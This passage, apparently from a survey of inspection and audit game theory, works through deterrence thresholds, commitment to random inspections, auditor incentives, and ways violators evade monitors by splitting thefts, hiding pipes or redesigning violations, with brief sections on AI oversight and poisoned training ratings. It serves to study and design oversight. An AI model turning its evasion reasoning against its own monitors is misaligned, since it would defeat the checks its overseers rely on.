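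Real tax offices seem to run short of capacity. In 1979, according to figures quoted by Graetz and colleagues, the IRS matched tax returns against other records and found 9.4 million cases of under-reporting, of which it investigated 3.6 million. Those investigations brought in about ten times what they cost. An office with unlimited capacity would keep auditing until the next audit brought in only what it cost. The next investigation would have brought in less than the average one, but probably more than a tenth as much.

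The prediction of total collapse fits the evidence less well. In the 1984 model, if the fine equals the unpaid tax, a tax office must be able to audit more than half of all returns to rule out universal evasion by strategic taxpayers. The IRS was auditing about 2%, yet contemporary estimates put unreported income at 10 to 15% of taxable income, which is substantial but far from universal evasion. Many taxpayers may have been habitual compliers, and Graetz and colleagues note that this group could include wage earners with little opportunity to cheat.

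A collapse might also be hard to reverse. Kolokoltsov and colleagues add a social norm to their model, so that breaking the rule feels worse when few others do it. If the fine drops below a critical level, crime jumps and the norm weakens. Restoring the old fine then isn't enough to bring crime back down. Rehiring the inspectors could fail to reduce violations for the same reason.

### Spending a fixed budget unevenly

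An overseer with few inspections can sometimes do better by concentrating them. *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) studies a government that can forcibly collect from only some of the people who owe it money. Suppose 1,000 people each owe 100, the government can collect from 100 of them, and anyone can settle early for 50. If everyone else settles, a holdout is certain to lose 100, so it is better to settle. If nobody settles, each person has a 10% chance of losing 100, and that expected loss of 10 is much less than the 50 it takes to settle.

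Publishing an order of collection removes the bad equilibrium. The people at the top of the list know that the government will pursue them, so they settle. The government can then pursue the next people on the list, who expect this and settle too, and so on to the bottom. In the laboratory, the list improved on random collection only when players received updates on their position as others settled.

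*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports an experiment on 13,432 people in a district of Lima who were late with their property taxes. The city could order banks to hand over money from about 400 accounts a month. In one group, it warned everybody at once, as usual. In the other, it gave short deadlines to a small batch of taxpayers and moved on to new ones as people paid. It seized money 531 times in the first group and 533 times in the second, but collected 9.2% more tax from the second over five months. The estimate falls to 7.5% after a correction for a few large payments.

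The experiment supports concentrating threats, but it doesn't show that the district was near a collapse, since most residents paid on time. People also responded strongly to legal notices that the city rarely enforced, which makes it doubtful that they were calculating the odds as the theory assumes.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that singling out a group can reduce crime even when its members are no more likely to offend than anyone else. In its example, half of 100 citizens never commit crimes, and the other half do unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 potential criminals offend. Now suppose 50 citizens have brown eyes and 50 have blue, with 25 potential criminals in each group. If the police check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential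 criminals with blue eyes offend.

The overseer with 2,000 factories could do something similar. Its 100 inspections deter nobody if it spreads them evenly. If it announced that it would inspect only the 950 factories on the north bank of the river, their chance of a visit would be 10.5%, and they would stop dumping. This works only if factories can't move to the south bank. The overseer would also have to keep inspecting 950 factories it knew were clean while ignoring 1,050 it knew were dumping, even though on any given day it would rather inspect the ones that were dumping.

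## How much does it help if the overseer can commit to a monitoring rate?

So far, nothing the overseer announced earlier has bound its decision to inspect. Suppose instead that it can announce a monitoring rate and keep to it whatever it finds. If it announces 10.1%, dumping is worth 1 − 1.01 = −0.01 to the factory, so the factory always complies. The overseer spends 0.101 × 5, or about 0.5 per case, and the river suffers no harm. Without commitment, the overseer loses 5.

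The monitoring rate is almost the same with or without commitment, but a committed overseer doesn't need any dumping to justify its inspections, so the dumping can stop. The factory is no worse off, since its average payoff is 0 either way.

In general, the overseer loses k without commitment and about k × g/p with it, so a higher penalty reduces its loss when it can commit. Doubling the fine to 20 halves the monitoring rate the overseer needs and lowers its loss to about 0.25. This is Becker's result again, and Tsebelis's paradox disappears because the overseer no longer reacts to the drop in violations.

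Economists call the player who commits first the leader, and this kind of game a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. At a rate of exactly 10%, the factory is indifferent between complying and dumping. The overseer loses 0.5 if the factory complies, but 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5 if it always dumps. Maschler assumed that an indifferent party would choose whatever suited the overseer. Von Stengel explains that this assumption matters little, because the overseer can always remove the indifference by raising the rate a tiny amount.

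Commitment matters more as inspections get more expensive.

| Cost of an inspection | 5 | 20 | 80 | 120 | 900 | 1,100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violation rate without commitment | 5% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Violation rate with commitment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overseer's average loss without commitment | 5 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Overseer's average loss with commitment | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 90 | 100 |

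Without commitment, the overseer gives up once k passes 100. With commitment, monitoring is worthwhile as long as k × g/p is less than r, or

k < r × p/g

which is 1,000. An inspection that costs 120 can't pay for itself by stopping one factory from dumping. But one inspection in every ten cases deters dumping in all ten, which would have done 1,000 worth of harm.

The same reasoning applies when most factories would comply anyway. If only 3% are willing to dump, an uncommitted overseer never inspects and loses 3 per case. A committed one deters the 3% at a cost of 0.5. But commitment doesn't reduce the number of inspections needed for deterrence, so an overseer with 100 inspections a day and 2,000 factories still can't deter them all with a fine of 10.

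### Why the promise is hard to keep

Once every factory complies, inspections find no violations. The factories have already decided what to do today, so an overseer that quietly skipped today's visits would save 0.5 per case and lose nothing. The same reasoning would apply tomorrow. If the factories expect this, they ignore the announcement, and the result is again 5% dumping and a loss of 5.

An overseer that breaks a promise to inspect at random is also hard to catch. At a monitoring rate of 10%, a factory has a 35% chance of going ten days without a visit, so a ten-day gap is very weak evidence of a broken promise. A fifty-day gap would be much more suspicious, since the chance of that is about 0.5%. Cutting the rate from 10% to 8% would be enough to make every factory better off dumping, but a standard statistical test would need well over a thousand cases to detect the change reliably.

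*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) lists similar obstacles to commitment. Courts have trouble verifying that someone broke a promise that involved chance, and politicians may press a regulator to drop a policy that looks wasteful after the fact.

In *Relational Enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the tension between trust and oversight. From the early 2000s, the US aviation regulator increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed insufficient oversight. The case shows how reasonable cutting back can look at the time, though it doesn't prove that the regulator relaxed because it had found nothing wrong.

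Ahmadzadeh cites a 1997 model by Fahad Khalil in which the overseer can write a contract but can't commit to auditing the other party. Any such contract has to leave that party some reason to cheat occasionally, because an overseer that was sure of compliance would never pay for an audit.

### The best audit rules for an office that can commit

In the tax example, an office that commits to auditing slightly more than 10% of low reports deters all 240 strategic high earners. Only the 360 people with low incomes then file low reports, so the office audits about 36 of them.

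An audit costs 1, and each of the 640 high earners owes 1 more in tax than a low earner. An office that commits to an audit rate collects this extra 640 and spends 36 on audits, so it keeps 604. Without commitment, 40 of the high earners lie, and the fines from those the office catches just cover the cost of the audits, so it keeps 600. The gain from commitment is less than 1%, far smaller than in the factory example, because an undetected lie costs the office only the missing tax, whereas dumping does a hundred times as much harm as it saves the factory.

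The gain from commitment grows as audits become more expensive. When an audit costs 2, the office is left with 568 if it can commit and 550 if it can't. When an audit costs 5, an office that can't commit gives up auditing and collects 400, while one that can is left with 460.

The office needs far fewer audits if it chooses whom to audit based on what people report. Auditing 10% of all 1,000 returns at random would also deter lying, but it would take 100 audits instead of 36, and most would be of people who had reported high incomes. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, studied a rule of this kind for a population with many income levels. The office audits everyone who reports less than a cut-off and nobody who reports more. They found that random audits never do better than the best cut-off rule and sometimes do worse.

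An awkward side effect of the rule is that the office audits only people with no incentive to lie, as Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about this research, points out. If the cut-off is $40,000, someone who earns $90,000 can report $40,000 without being audited. Someone who earns $30,000 is certain to be audited, and so reports honestly. The audits bring in no money, but without them the high earners would report even less.

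In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) looked for the best rule when the authority can choose the payments as well as the audits. In their efficient schemes, the chance of an audit falls gradually as reported wealth rises, and some people receive a rebate after an audit, which Caltech describes as a reward for those the audit shows to be honest.

Suppose the overseer pays 10 to every factory it inspects and finds clean. Dumping now risks losing this payment as well as a fine of 10, so a monitoring rate of 5% is enough. If an inspection costs 20, the overseer spends 0.05 × (20 + 10) = 1.5 per case, compared with 2 without the reward. If an inspection costs only 5, it spends 0.75 with the reward and 0.5 without it. In this example, rewards save money only when an inspection costs more than the fine, unless the overseer can recover the rewards through a charge on every factory.

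Border didn't expect rebates to become law. He doubted that it was fair to give money to only some honest taxpayers, chosen at random, and he thought politicians would be unwilling to reward people for doing their duty. But random audits don't depend on rebates. Ahmadzadeh credits Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png with showing in 1989 that random verification can also be the best policy when the person reporting dislikes risk.

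### When everyone coordinates against the office

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that if the announced audit rates allow several equilibria, the agents pick the one that is worst for the overseer. Under that assumption, all the factories would dump at a monitoring rate of exactly 10%, and the overseer would lose 90.5. At 10.1% it would lose about 0.5, and at 10.01% slightly less. For any rate above 10%, a slightly lower rate that is still above 10% would be better.

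Das and colleagues prove that some audit games have no exact optimum for this reason. They also give an algorithm that comes as close to the best achievable result as the overseer likes and stays fast even with many types of agent. A second algorithm learns which audit rates work when the population changes and the overseer doesn't know how many agents of each type there are. Over many rounds, its average result approaches that of the best fixed policy.

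They also prove, in contrast to Tsebelis's result, that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can never leave a committed overseer worse off. If the penalty doubles, the overseer can halve the audit rate, which saves money and leaves the agents' incentives unchanged. But deterring every lie isn't always best. In their simulations, when most agents are of the highest type, the overseer does better by letting the rest falsely claim to be that type than by paying for the audits that would stop them.

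The overseer could also let the audit rate depend on what people report as a group, for example by threatening to audit everyone if too many claim low incomes. Das and colleagues prove that this has no advantage over fixed rates, as long as penalties don't rise faster than payments as claims get larger. All these proofs assume that an audit always reveals the truth and that the population is so large that one person's report doesn't affect the totals.

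A fixed rate also removes the bad equilibrium in which so many people lie that each is unlikely to be audited. An office that commits to auditing 10% of low reports, however many it receives, needs enough capacity for 60 audits in case all 240 strategic taxpayers lie. If taxpayers believe it has this capacity, nobody lies, and it carries out only 36 audits.

### Making the promise credible

An overseer can commit to a monitoring rate by letting a machine decide when to inspect. Von Stengel, following Maschler, imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides in each period whether to inspect, with odds that the other side can verify. The American tax system had something similar in the 1980s. A computer compared tax returns with the income that employers reported and flagged mismatches for audit. Caltech describes this as the closest the IRS came to committing in advance, because everyone knew that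 under-reporting wages would trigger an audit. For most other audits, the IRS picked returns using a secret formula, so taxpayers had no announced rate to respond to.

The IRS also audited 50,000 returns at random every two or three years and used the results to build the formula. An overseer that wants to learn from its inspections has a reason to keep inspecting even when it expects to find no violations, so this motive can partly substitute for commitment. A developer training an AI model can instead commit by writing a fixed rate of random review into the training process.

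Reputation can also give an inspector the benefits of commitment. Andreozzi shows that a forward-looking inspector who faces a population of short-sighted offenders gets the same payoff as one who can commit. Such an inspector is willing to pay for inspections that find nothing today because the offenders would otherwise learn that offending is profitable.

Wagner and Knoepfle reach full compliance in a different way, by having the overseer inspect at fixed, predictable times. If the overseer skips a scheduled visit, the inspected party notices, concludes that the overseer is no longer vigilant and stops making an effort. The overseer keeps to the schedule to avoid this. Random visits wouldn't support a reputation for vigilance in this way, because the inspected party couldn't tell a skipped visit from one that was never due.

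Predictable inspections work in their model because non-compliance persists. A badly maintained machine will probably still be in that state when the inspector arrives, but a factory that dumps waste on Monday can be clean by a scheduled visit on Tuesday. The overseer also has to treat confessions leniently. A party that reports its own failure pays a fine but faces no inspections until it complies again, and reporting early costs it less than waiting for the inspector to discover the failure.

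Even in this model, the overseer would spend less if it could commit to random inspections. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest having one institution plan the inspections and another carry them out, or sampling cases at random and publishing records that anyone can verify.

In Ahmadzadeh's model, a regulator sets pollution standards for a firm without knowing how clean the firm's technology is, and the firm can shut down if the standard is too strict. If the regulator can't commit to inspecting but can commit to a standard, it can still make an inspection credible. It commits to imposing an impossibly strict standard whenever it skips an inspection it was supposed to carry out. The firm would then shut down and the regulator would gain nothing, so the regulator prefers to inspect. This works only for inspections that are certain to take place, so the regulator loses the savings from inspecting at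 random.

Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) show in *Delegation as Commitment* that a government can achieve the same welfare as under full commitment by giving control of tax audits to a manager and paying the manager according to publicly observable totals. The government would do less well if it kept control of the audits and committed itself only to the same totals.

Suppose the environment ministry pays a separate agency 5.5 for each documented visit, up to 10.1% of cases, and each visit costs the agency 5. The agency earns 0.5 per visit whether or not it finds anything, so it has no reason to inspect less when the river is clean. The ministry pays about 0.56 per case, slightly more than it would if it could commit to the rate itself. But it may be tempted to cancel the contract once dumping stops, so the contract has to be harder to change than an inspection schedule.

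Pollrich, in *Mediated Audits*, studies a third-party mediator who receives the inspected party's report, assigns a contract and recommends whether to audit. The overseer can ignore the recommendation, so the mediator has to choose recommendations that the overseer will want to follow.

### Inspectors with their own incentives

An agency that earns the same amount for every visit has little reason to refuse a bribe. A factory caught dumping would pay up to 10 to avoid the fine. If the usual bribe is 5, being caught costs the factory only 5, so the monitoring rate needed to deter dumping doubles to 20%. The ministry could prevent this by paying the inspector at least 10 for each violation reported, but such rewards cause other problems.

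*Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) applies this objection to the cut-off rule. Under that rule, the cheating firms all report an income at the cut-off, where nobody audits them, and the firms that report less are honest. Auditors whose pay depends on the evasion they uncover would ignore the rule and audit the cheating firms at the cut-off, while auditors who got nothing for their work would not audit at all.

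Di Porto and colleagues tested their model on data from INPS, the Italian agency that audits firms' labour taxes. The data were consistent with auditors trying to catch as many cheats as possible. They estimated that a centrally enforced cut-off rule would raise revenue by only about 5%, partly because the agency was already collecting more than 80% of the theoretical maximum. This estimate depends heavily on their model, since the agency audited very few firms and didn't choose them at random.

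In the ordinary inspection game, rewarding inspectors for catches reduces crime. Andreozzi showed in 2004 that these rewards can increase crime if the inspector moves first. Suppose an inspector loses 5 in effort by making a visit and 1 in embarrassment by missing a violation. With a bonus of 8 for each catch, the inspector gains 9 by catching a violation instead of missing it, so without commitment the violation rate is 5/9, or 56%. A bonus of 20 lowers it to 5/21, or 24%.

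Suppose the inspector chooses his monitoring rate and the factories see it before they decide. If the rate is slightly above 10%, they all comply, and he loses 0.5 on average. If it is slightly below 10%, they all dump. With a bonus of 8, he then averages 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so he prefers to deter them. With a bonus of 20, he averages 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.6, so he keeps his rate just low enough for everyone to dump, and the violation rate rises from 0% to 100%.

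The effect requires an inspector who moves first and benefits from finding violations. Von Stengel's proof that commitment leads to compliance rules out the effect by requiring that the inspector prefer compliance to violation at the deterrence threshold. An environment ministry that cares about the river easily meets this condition, but an inspector paid a large bonus for finding violations may not.

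Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both Eyes Open*, use an evolutionary model to examine how a government should pay private auditors of AI developers. In the model, developers and auditors tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. If the government pays auditors only for catching unsafe behaviour, auditors earn nothing when developers behave well, and so have little reason to invest in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors by default and withholding payment when they turn out to have missed something they should have caught. The government then needs another way to find out what auditors missed. Bova and colleagues did not test the scheme on real auditors.

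Commitment can also leave the overseer worse off if it would otherwise see what the inspected party was doing before deciding whether to inspect. Avenhaus and colleagues dismissed the idea that an offender could move first, arguing that nobody can credibly commit to breaking the law, but *Commitment versus Flexibility* argues that some violations are visible and hard to reverse, so the enforcer can respond to them. If the overseer could see which factories were dumping all their waste before it sent its inspectors, it would inspect only those. None would then dump, and the overseer would spend nothing, which is better than committing to a 10.1% rate. But if factories could dump any fraction of their waste, each would dump just under 5% of it, because the harm would then be slightly less than the cost of an inspection and the overseer would not inspect.

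### Security games and AI oversight

Stackelberg security games are models in which the overseer commits first. A defender with limited resources chooses how to spread them at random over several targets. An attacker then learns the odds, but not the day's schedule, and picks a target. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard have used such models to plan patrols.

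Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using these games for AI oversight. Developers use human ratings to train language models, and somebody could deliberately submit false ratings to change how a model behaves. Studies that Kim and colleagues cite found that corrupting 1–5% of the ratings can have a noticeable effect. They propose that developers commit to random checks, concentrating on the ratings with the most influence on the model. They also suggest using security games to decide how to divide reviewers among areas such as coding and medicine, and which models to trust with which tasks.

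They present these as research directions, without theorems or experiments. They treat the people and institutions around the model as the strategic players, along with failures that behave like a worst-case opponent, and deliberately avoid attributing agency to the model. The hardest practical problem may be estimating the payoffs. An airport has a fairly clear list of targets, but a language model can fail in an enormous number of ways, and a developer may not know how much harm each would do. The attacker may also know only part of the checking policy. Kim and colleagues consider it cautious to assume full knowledge, since a policy that works against a well-informed attacker will probably work against others too.

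## What changes when inspections are few, miss violations or can be evaded?

### When inspections can run out

A treaty may allow an inspector only a few visits a year, and an inspector who has used them all can't deter violations for the rest of the year. In Dresher's game, the inspector spreads i inspections over n periods, with i smaller than n. The inspected party sees and counts each visit, and can break the rule at most once. The inspector scores 1 for catching the violation, −1 for missing it and 0 if there isn't one, and the inspected party's score is the negative of the inspector's.

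Let W(n, i) be the inspector's average score with n periods and i inspections left, if both sides play as well as they can. The inspector's payoffs in the current period are then:

| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector inspects | W(n − 1, i − 1) | 1 |
| Inspector does not inspect | W(n − 1, i) | −1 |

A violation decides the outcome of the game, because the inspector either catches it or misses it for good. If there is no violation, the players face a smaller version of the same game. Eventually they reach one of two easy cases. If at least as many inspections as periods remain, the inspector can check every period and W is 0. If no inspections remain, violating is safe and W is −1.

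Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods. If the inspector uses it in the first period and finds nothing, none is left for the second period, which is then worth −1 to the inspector. If the inspector saves it and the other side complies, the second period is certain to be inspected and is worth 0. Let x be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. A violation in that period then gives the inspector x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 on average, and compliance gives −x. These are equal when x is 1/3, which gives the inspector an average score of −1/3. The same kind of calculation shows that the inspected party violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

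The inspector's loss of 1/3 equals the chance that it runs out of inspections before the last period. The two are equal for any number of periods, because the inspected party can always do as well by waiting for the inspections to run out as by violating earlier. With ten periods, the loss is 0.82 if the inspector has one inspection and 0.20 if it has five.

The factory loses 9 if it is caught dumping and gains 1 if it gets away with it. Suppose it can dump on one of ten days and the overseer has one inspection. In equilibrium, the overseer inspects on each of the first nine days with probability 1/19 and on the last day with probability 10/19. The factory still gains 9/19, or about 0.47, on average, but only because it can see when the inspection has been used. If the overseer could hide its visit, it could pick one of the ten days at random. The factory would then face a 10% chance of inspection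 whenever it dumped, which is exactly the deterrence threshold, and its average gain would be zero.

Von Stengel extended the game to several violations with different rewards. A state stealing nuclear material, for example, might value the last theft most because it completes a bomb. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, and the penalty is proportional to the reward the violator would have gained from it.

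Under these assumptions, the inspector's best strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. This is convenient because an inspector normally can't know how many violations it has missed. With three periods, one inspection, and equal rewards and penalties, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4, whether the other side plans one violation or two. The other side's chance of violating in that period rises from 1/4 if it plans one violation to 5/12 if it plans two. Von Stengel also proved that the result requires proportional penalties. With any other penalties, the inspector would want to know about the violations it missed.

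Commitment helps the inspector less here than in the previous section. An inspector who commits to the same probabilities gets full compliance only while inspections remain, and the other side violates as soon as they run out. Suppose that the inspector's payoff from catching a violation is -0.5 instead of 1, because the inspector would have preferred the other side to keep the treaty. In the two-period game, commitment then lowers the probability of a violation from 7/9 to 1/3 and the inspector's average loss from 2/3 to 1/3. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device, so there would be no fixed stock of inspections to run out.

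### Random visits or a timetable?

A restaurant that knows the hygiene inspector comes every hundred days can put off cleaning its kitchen until the day before. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call this "window dressing" and ask when a regulator should still prefer fixed inspection dates. In their model, a firm's quality changes slowly and depends partly on its effort. The firm cares about its reputation, which changes when the regulator publishes its findings, and there are no fines. The regulator can commit to any inspection schedule.

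If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm making an effort, inspections should be random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. If it mainly wants to know the firm's quality, inspections should be periodic. A random visit may come the day after the last one, when there is almost nothing new to learn, whereas the regulator can schedule a periodic visit for when it has become unsure again.

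When both aims matter, the best policy is a mixture. After an inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length from further inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms and moves the rest to a pool from which it picks at random. Varas and colleagues note that restaurant inspections are typically random, while the US aviation regulator requires certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. The aviation rule fits their account if knowing about a hazard is what prevents a crash.

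Another explanation for the aircraft checks, from Wagner and Knoepfle, is that an overseer that can't commit may need a timetable, as the previous section described. They also show that the cost of enforcing compliance by timetable grows without limit as lapses become shorter, because the overseer has to visit more often to find them. The cost of random inspections under commitment falls as lapses shorten.

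An overseer who cannot commit to an inspection plan in advance may still inspect at random. In a model by Achim and Knoepfle (2025), an overseer repeatedly decides whether to approve resources for someone who must work to stay eligible. When trust is high, effort and oversight substitute for each other over time, and the overseer inspects at random, much as in the basic game. When trust is low, effort and oversight reinforce each other, so there may be several equilibria.

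### When inspections make mistakes

An inspector can miss a hidden pipe or mistake harmless foam for pollution. Let d be the chance that an inspection detects a violation, and f the chance that it wrongly flags a factory that complied. Suppose for now that every flagged factory pays the fine, whether or not it committed a violation.

A complying factory now expects to lose m × f × p. A factory that dumps expects g − m × d × p. The two are equal when

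m × p × (d − f) = g, or m = g / (p(d − f))

With perfect inspections, d is 1 and f is 0, which gives g/p again. False alarms raise the deterrence threshold because the factory can be punished even when it complies, so it has less to lose by dumping.

| Chance of detecting a violation (d) | Chance of a false alarm (f) | Deterrence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 0% | 12.5% |
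| 80% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% | None |

Since the overseer can't inspect more than 100% of cases, no monitoring rate deters dumping when d − f is below g/p, here 10%. In the last row, a factory inspected every day would pay an average of 7.5 in fines if it complied and 8 if it dumped. Dumping adds only 0.5 in fines, less than the gain of 1, so the factory dumps. The overseer keeps inspecting because an inspection that costs 5 has an 80% chance of preventing 100 in harm. In equilibrium, the overseer inspects every case and the factory dumps every time.

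A fine of 25 would make deterrence possible in that row, at a monitoring rate of 80%. But a factory that complied would pay an average of 15 a day in undeserved fines, and would probably be better off closing.

An appeal process helps much more. If a wrongly flagged factory can prove its innocence and loses only 2 in time and legal fees, the threshold in the last row is 1/(0.8 × 10 − 0.75 × 2), or 15.4%. An inspection that flags most factories can therefore work as a first stage if a more accurate check follows it.

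Mistakes raise the violation rate too. If d is 80%, inspecting a factory that is dumping prevents 80 in harm on average instead of 100, so v rises from 5% to 5/80, or 6.25%. If f is also 10% and each false alarm costs the overseer 20 to sort out, the violation rate has to reach 8.5% before inspections are worthwhile. At that rate, about 57% of flagged factories have done nothing wrong.

An overseer that could commit to a monitoring rate would need one slightly above 14.3% in this case. Every factory would then comply, so the overseer would know that every factory it fined was innocent. It would have to keep fining them anyway, which seems harder to defend in public than inspections that find nothing.

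Enforcement can be weak even when the inspection rate and the detection rate each look respectable. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control it checks. The chance of catching a particular fault is therefore 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and 68.6% over three. The book recommends raising the detection rate, d, or choosing the controls more carefully rather than hiring more auditors, since automated checks can raise d at almost no extra cost. That advice depends on the false-alarm rate, f, staying low, because an automated check that flags more faulty and sound controls alike may leave d − f no larger than before.

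The three-year figure also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of spotting the fault. If the audit's method could never reveal 20% of faults, but always found the rest when it checked the right control, the chance of detection over three years would be 62.7%. A company that knew which faults the method missed could leave only those unrepaired and face no risk of detection.

### Hiding a violation in measurement error

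The inspected party can often choose a violation with a low d. Nuclear inspectors met this problem in material accounting. They start with the stock at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what left and compare the result with the stock at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) explain in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* that the inspector then has to decide how large a difference justifies an alarm, since measurement error alone can produce a small one.

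Suppose the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the inspector raises an alarm if more than 3.3 kg appears to be missing. The chance of a false alarm is then 5%. The inspector would detect 80% of 5 kg thefts but only 26% of 2 kg thefts. Lowering the alarm level to 2 kg would raise those figures to 93% and 50%, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 16%. The inspector's choice of alarm level therefore affects both d and f, and the thief's choice of how much to take also affects d.

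A thief who needs 5 kg can lower the chance of detection by taking it in small amounts. Suppose the inspector takes stock five times and sets the alarm so that each stocktaking has a 1% chance of a false alarm, or about 5% altogether. Taking all 5 kg in one period has a 57% chance of triggering an alarm in that period. Taking 1 kg in each of the five periods has about a 16% chance of triggering any alarm, because each shortfall looks like an ordinary measurement error.

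The inspector can respond by adding up the differences from all five periods. An error in an intermediate stocktaking then cancels out, because an overestimate of the closing stock in one period is also an overestimate of the opening stock in the next. If all the error comes from measuring stock, only errors in the first and last stocktakings affect the total. The inspector has the same 80% chance of detecting the 5 kg however the thief divides it, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

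Avenhaus and Zamir prove that this cumulative test is part of the equilibrium when the plant operator picks the division that is hardest to detect and the inspector picks the test that works best against it. Their solution separates the game into two parts. In one, the players choose the division and the test, and in the other, they settle how likely a theft is and how many false alarms the inspector will accept. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that time doesn't matter, that the operator can't change plans halfway and that any amount below a critical total is useless to the operator.

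But the timing of detection often matters. Avenhaus and Krieger quote the stated aim of nuclear safeguards, to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", and a test at the end of the year may come after somebody has built the weapon. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore also study a version in which early detection is valuable and the operator can stop a theft partway. An operator who sees an unusually large shortfall on the books, perhaps because of an unlucky measurement, can abandon the theft before the next stocktaking. Avenhaus and Zamir found the equations for this version too complex to solve by hand, so they calculated numerical examples.

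### When a violator can redesign the violation

Some violators change the evidence itself. Dresher's 1962 memorandum allowed for an inspected party that tampers with the items or events to be sampled. Heyes (1994) describes extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to check.

Suppose the factory can spend 0.1 on a hidden pipe that reduces d from 80% to 40%, and there are no false alarms. Without the pipe, a monitoring rate of 12.5% would be enough to deter dumping. With the pipe, the factory would gain 1 − 0.1 − 0.125 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4 from dumping at that monitoring rate, so the overseer would need a rate of 22.5%. If the factory is going to dump, the pipe is worth buying at any monitoring rate above 2.5%, so more monitoring encourages concealment until the rate is high enough to stop the dumping.

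*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a violator that adapts after getting caught. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the harmful practice, the firm can stop or pay to redesign it into a modified violation that the regulator has to detect all over again. Because the severity of punishment is limited, the model has three kinds of equilibrium. The firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognises it and then stop, or keep redesigning indefinitely.

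A calculation with the factory's numbers shows how the three arise. Suppose each method of dumping gains the factory 1 a month until the overseer detects it, which brings a fine of 10. A new method costs another 10 to develop and is ready the next month. If the monthly chance of detection is 4%, a method lasts 25 months on average and gains 25. That covers both the fine and a new method, so the factory redesigns every time. If the chance is 6%, a method gains about 17. That covers the fine but not a redesign as well, so the first method is worth using but a replacement isn't worth developing. Above 10%, even the first method gains less than the fine, so the factory doesn't dump.

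| Monthly chance of detection | What each factory does | Detections per month among 100 factories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Dumps and keeps redesigning | 2 |
| 4% | Dumps and keeps redesigning | 4 |
| 6% | Dumps until caught, then stops | 6 at first, falling towards 0 |
| 12% | Complies | 0 |

Going from 2% to 4% doubles the overseer's casework, but all 100 factories still dump every month. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. Investment in AI monitoring can move firms from persistently redesigning to stopping once caught, but only if it passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring may produce more cases without reducing total harm.

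The chance of detection needed to stop a factory from redesigning its method rises if the factory can use AI too. If AI cut the redesign cost from 10 to 2, a method would need to gain only 12 to cover the fine and the cost of a replacement, and the threshold would rise from 5% to 8.3%. An overseer with a 6% chance of detection could previously stop a factory by catching it once, but the factory would now redesign its method and keep violating.

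Jin and colleagues find that when people must also review what the AI flags, false alarms matter as much as the intensity of detection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 factories are dumping, and the overseer's staff can review 85 flagged cases a month, chosen at random. A system that flags 80% of violators and 10% of the others produces 170 flags. The staff review half of them and confirm about 40 violations. A more sensitive system that flags 90% of violators and 30% of the others produces 360 flags, and the staff confirm only about 21 violations. If detection stayed at 80% and false alarms fell to 2%, they would confirm about 69. This limit resembles the fixed audit budget discussed earlier, except that here innocent cases can take up most of the capacity.

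These are theoretical results that depend on how much a redesign hides. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article with a similar framework, distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly an agency learns new patterns of conduct. It applies this idea to companies that use algorithms to keep prices high and to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the law is clearer but evasion is widespread. If each redesigned scam shares enough with the last one for investigators to recognise it sooner, the scammer gains less from redesigning and the threshold is easier to reach. The factory overseer could benefit similarly by testing the river downstream instead of looking for pipes, since a new pipe doesn't change what ends up in the water.

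## Do people behave as the model predicts?

In equilibrium, changing one side's payoffs should change only the other side's behaviour. In experiments where people play inspection games for money, they usually do respond to the other side's payoffs, but they also respond to their own.

### An experiment with real theft

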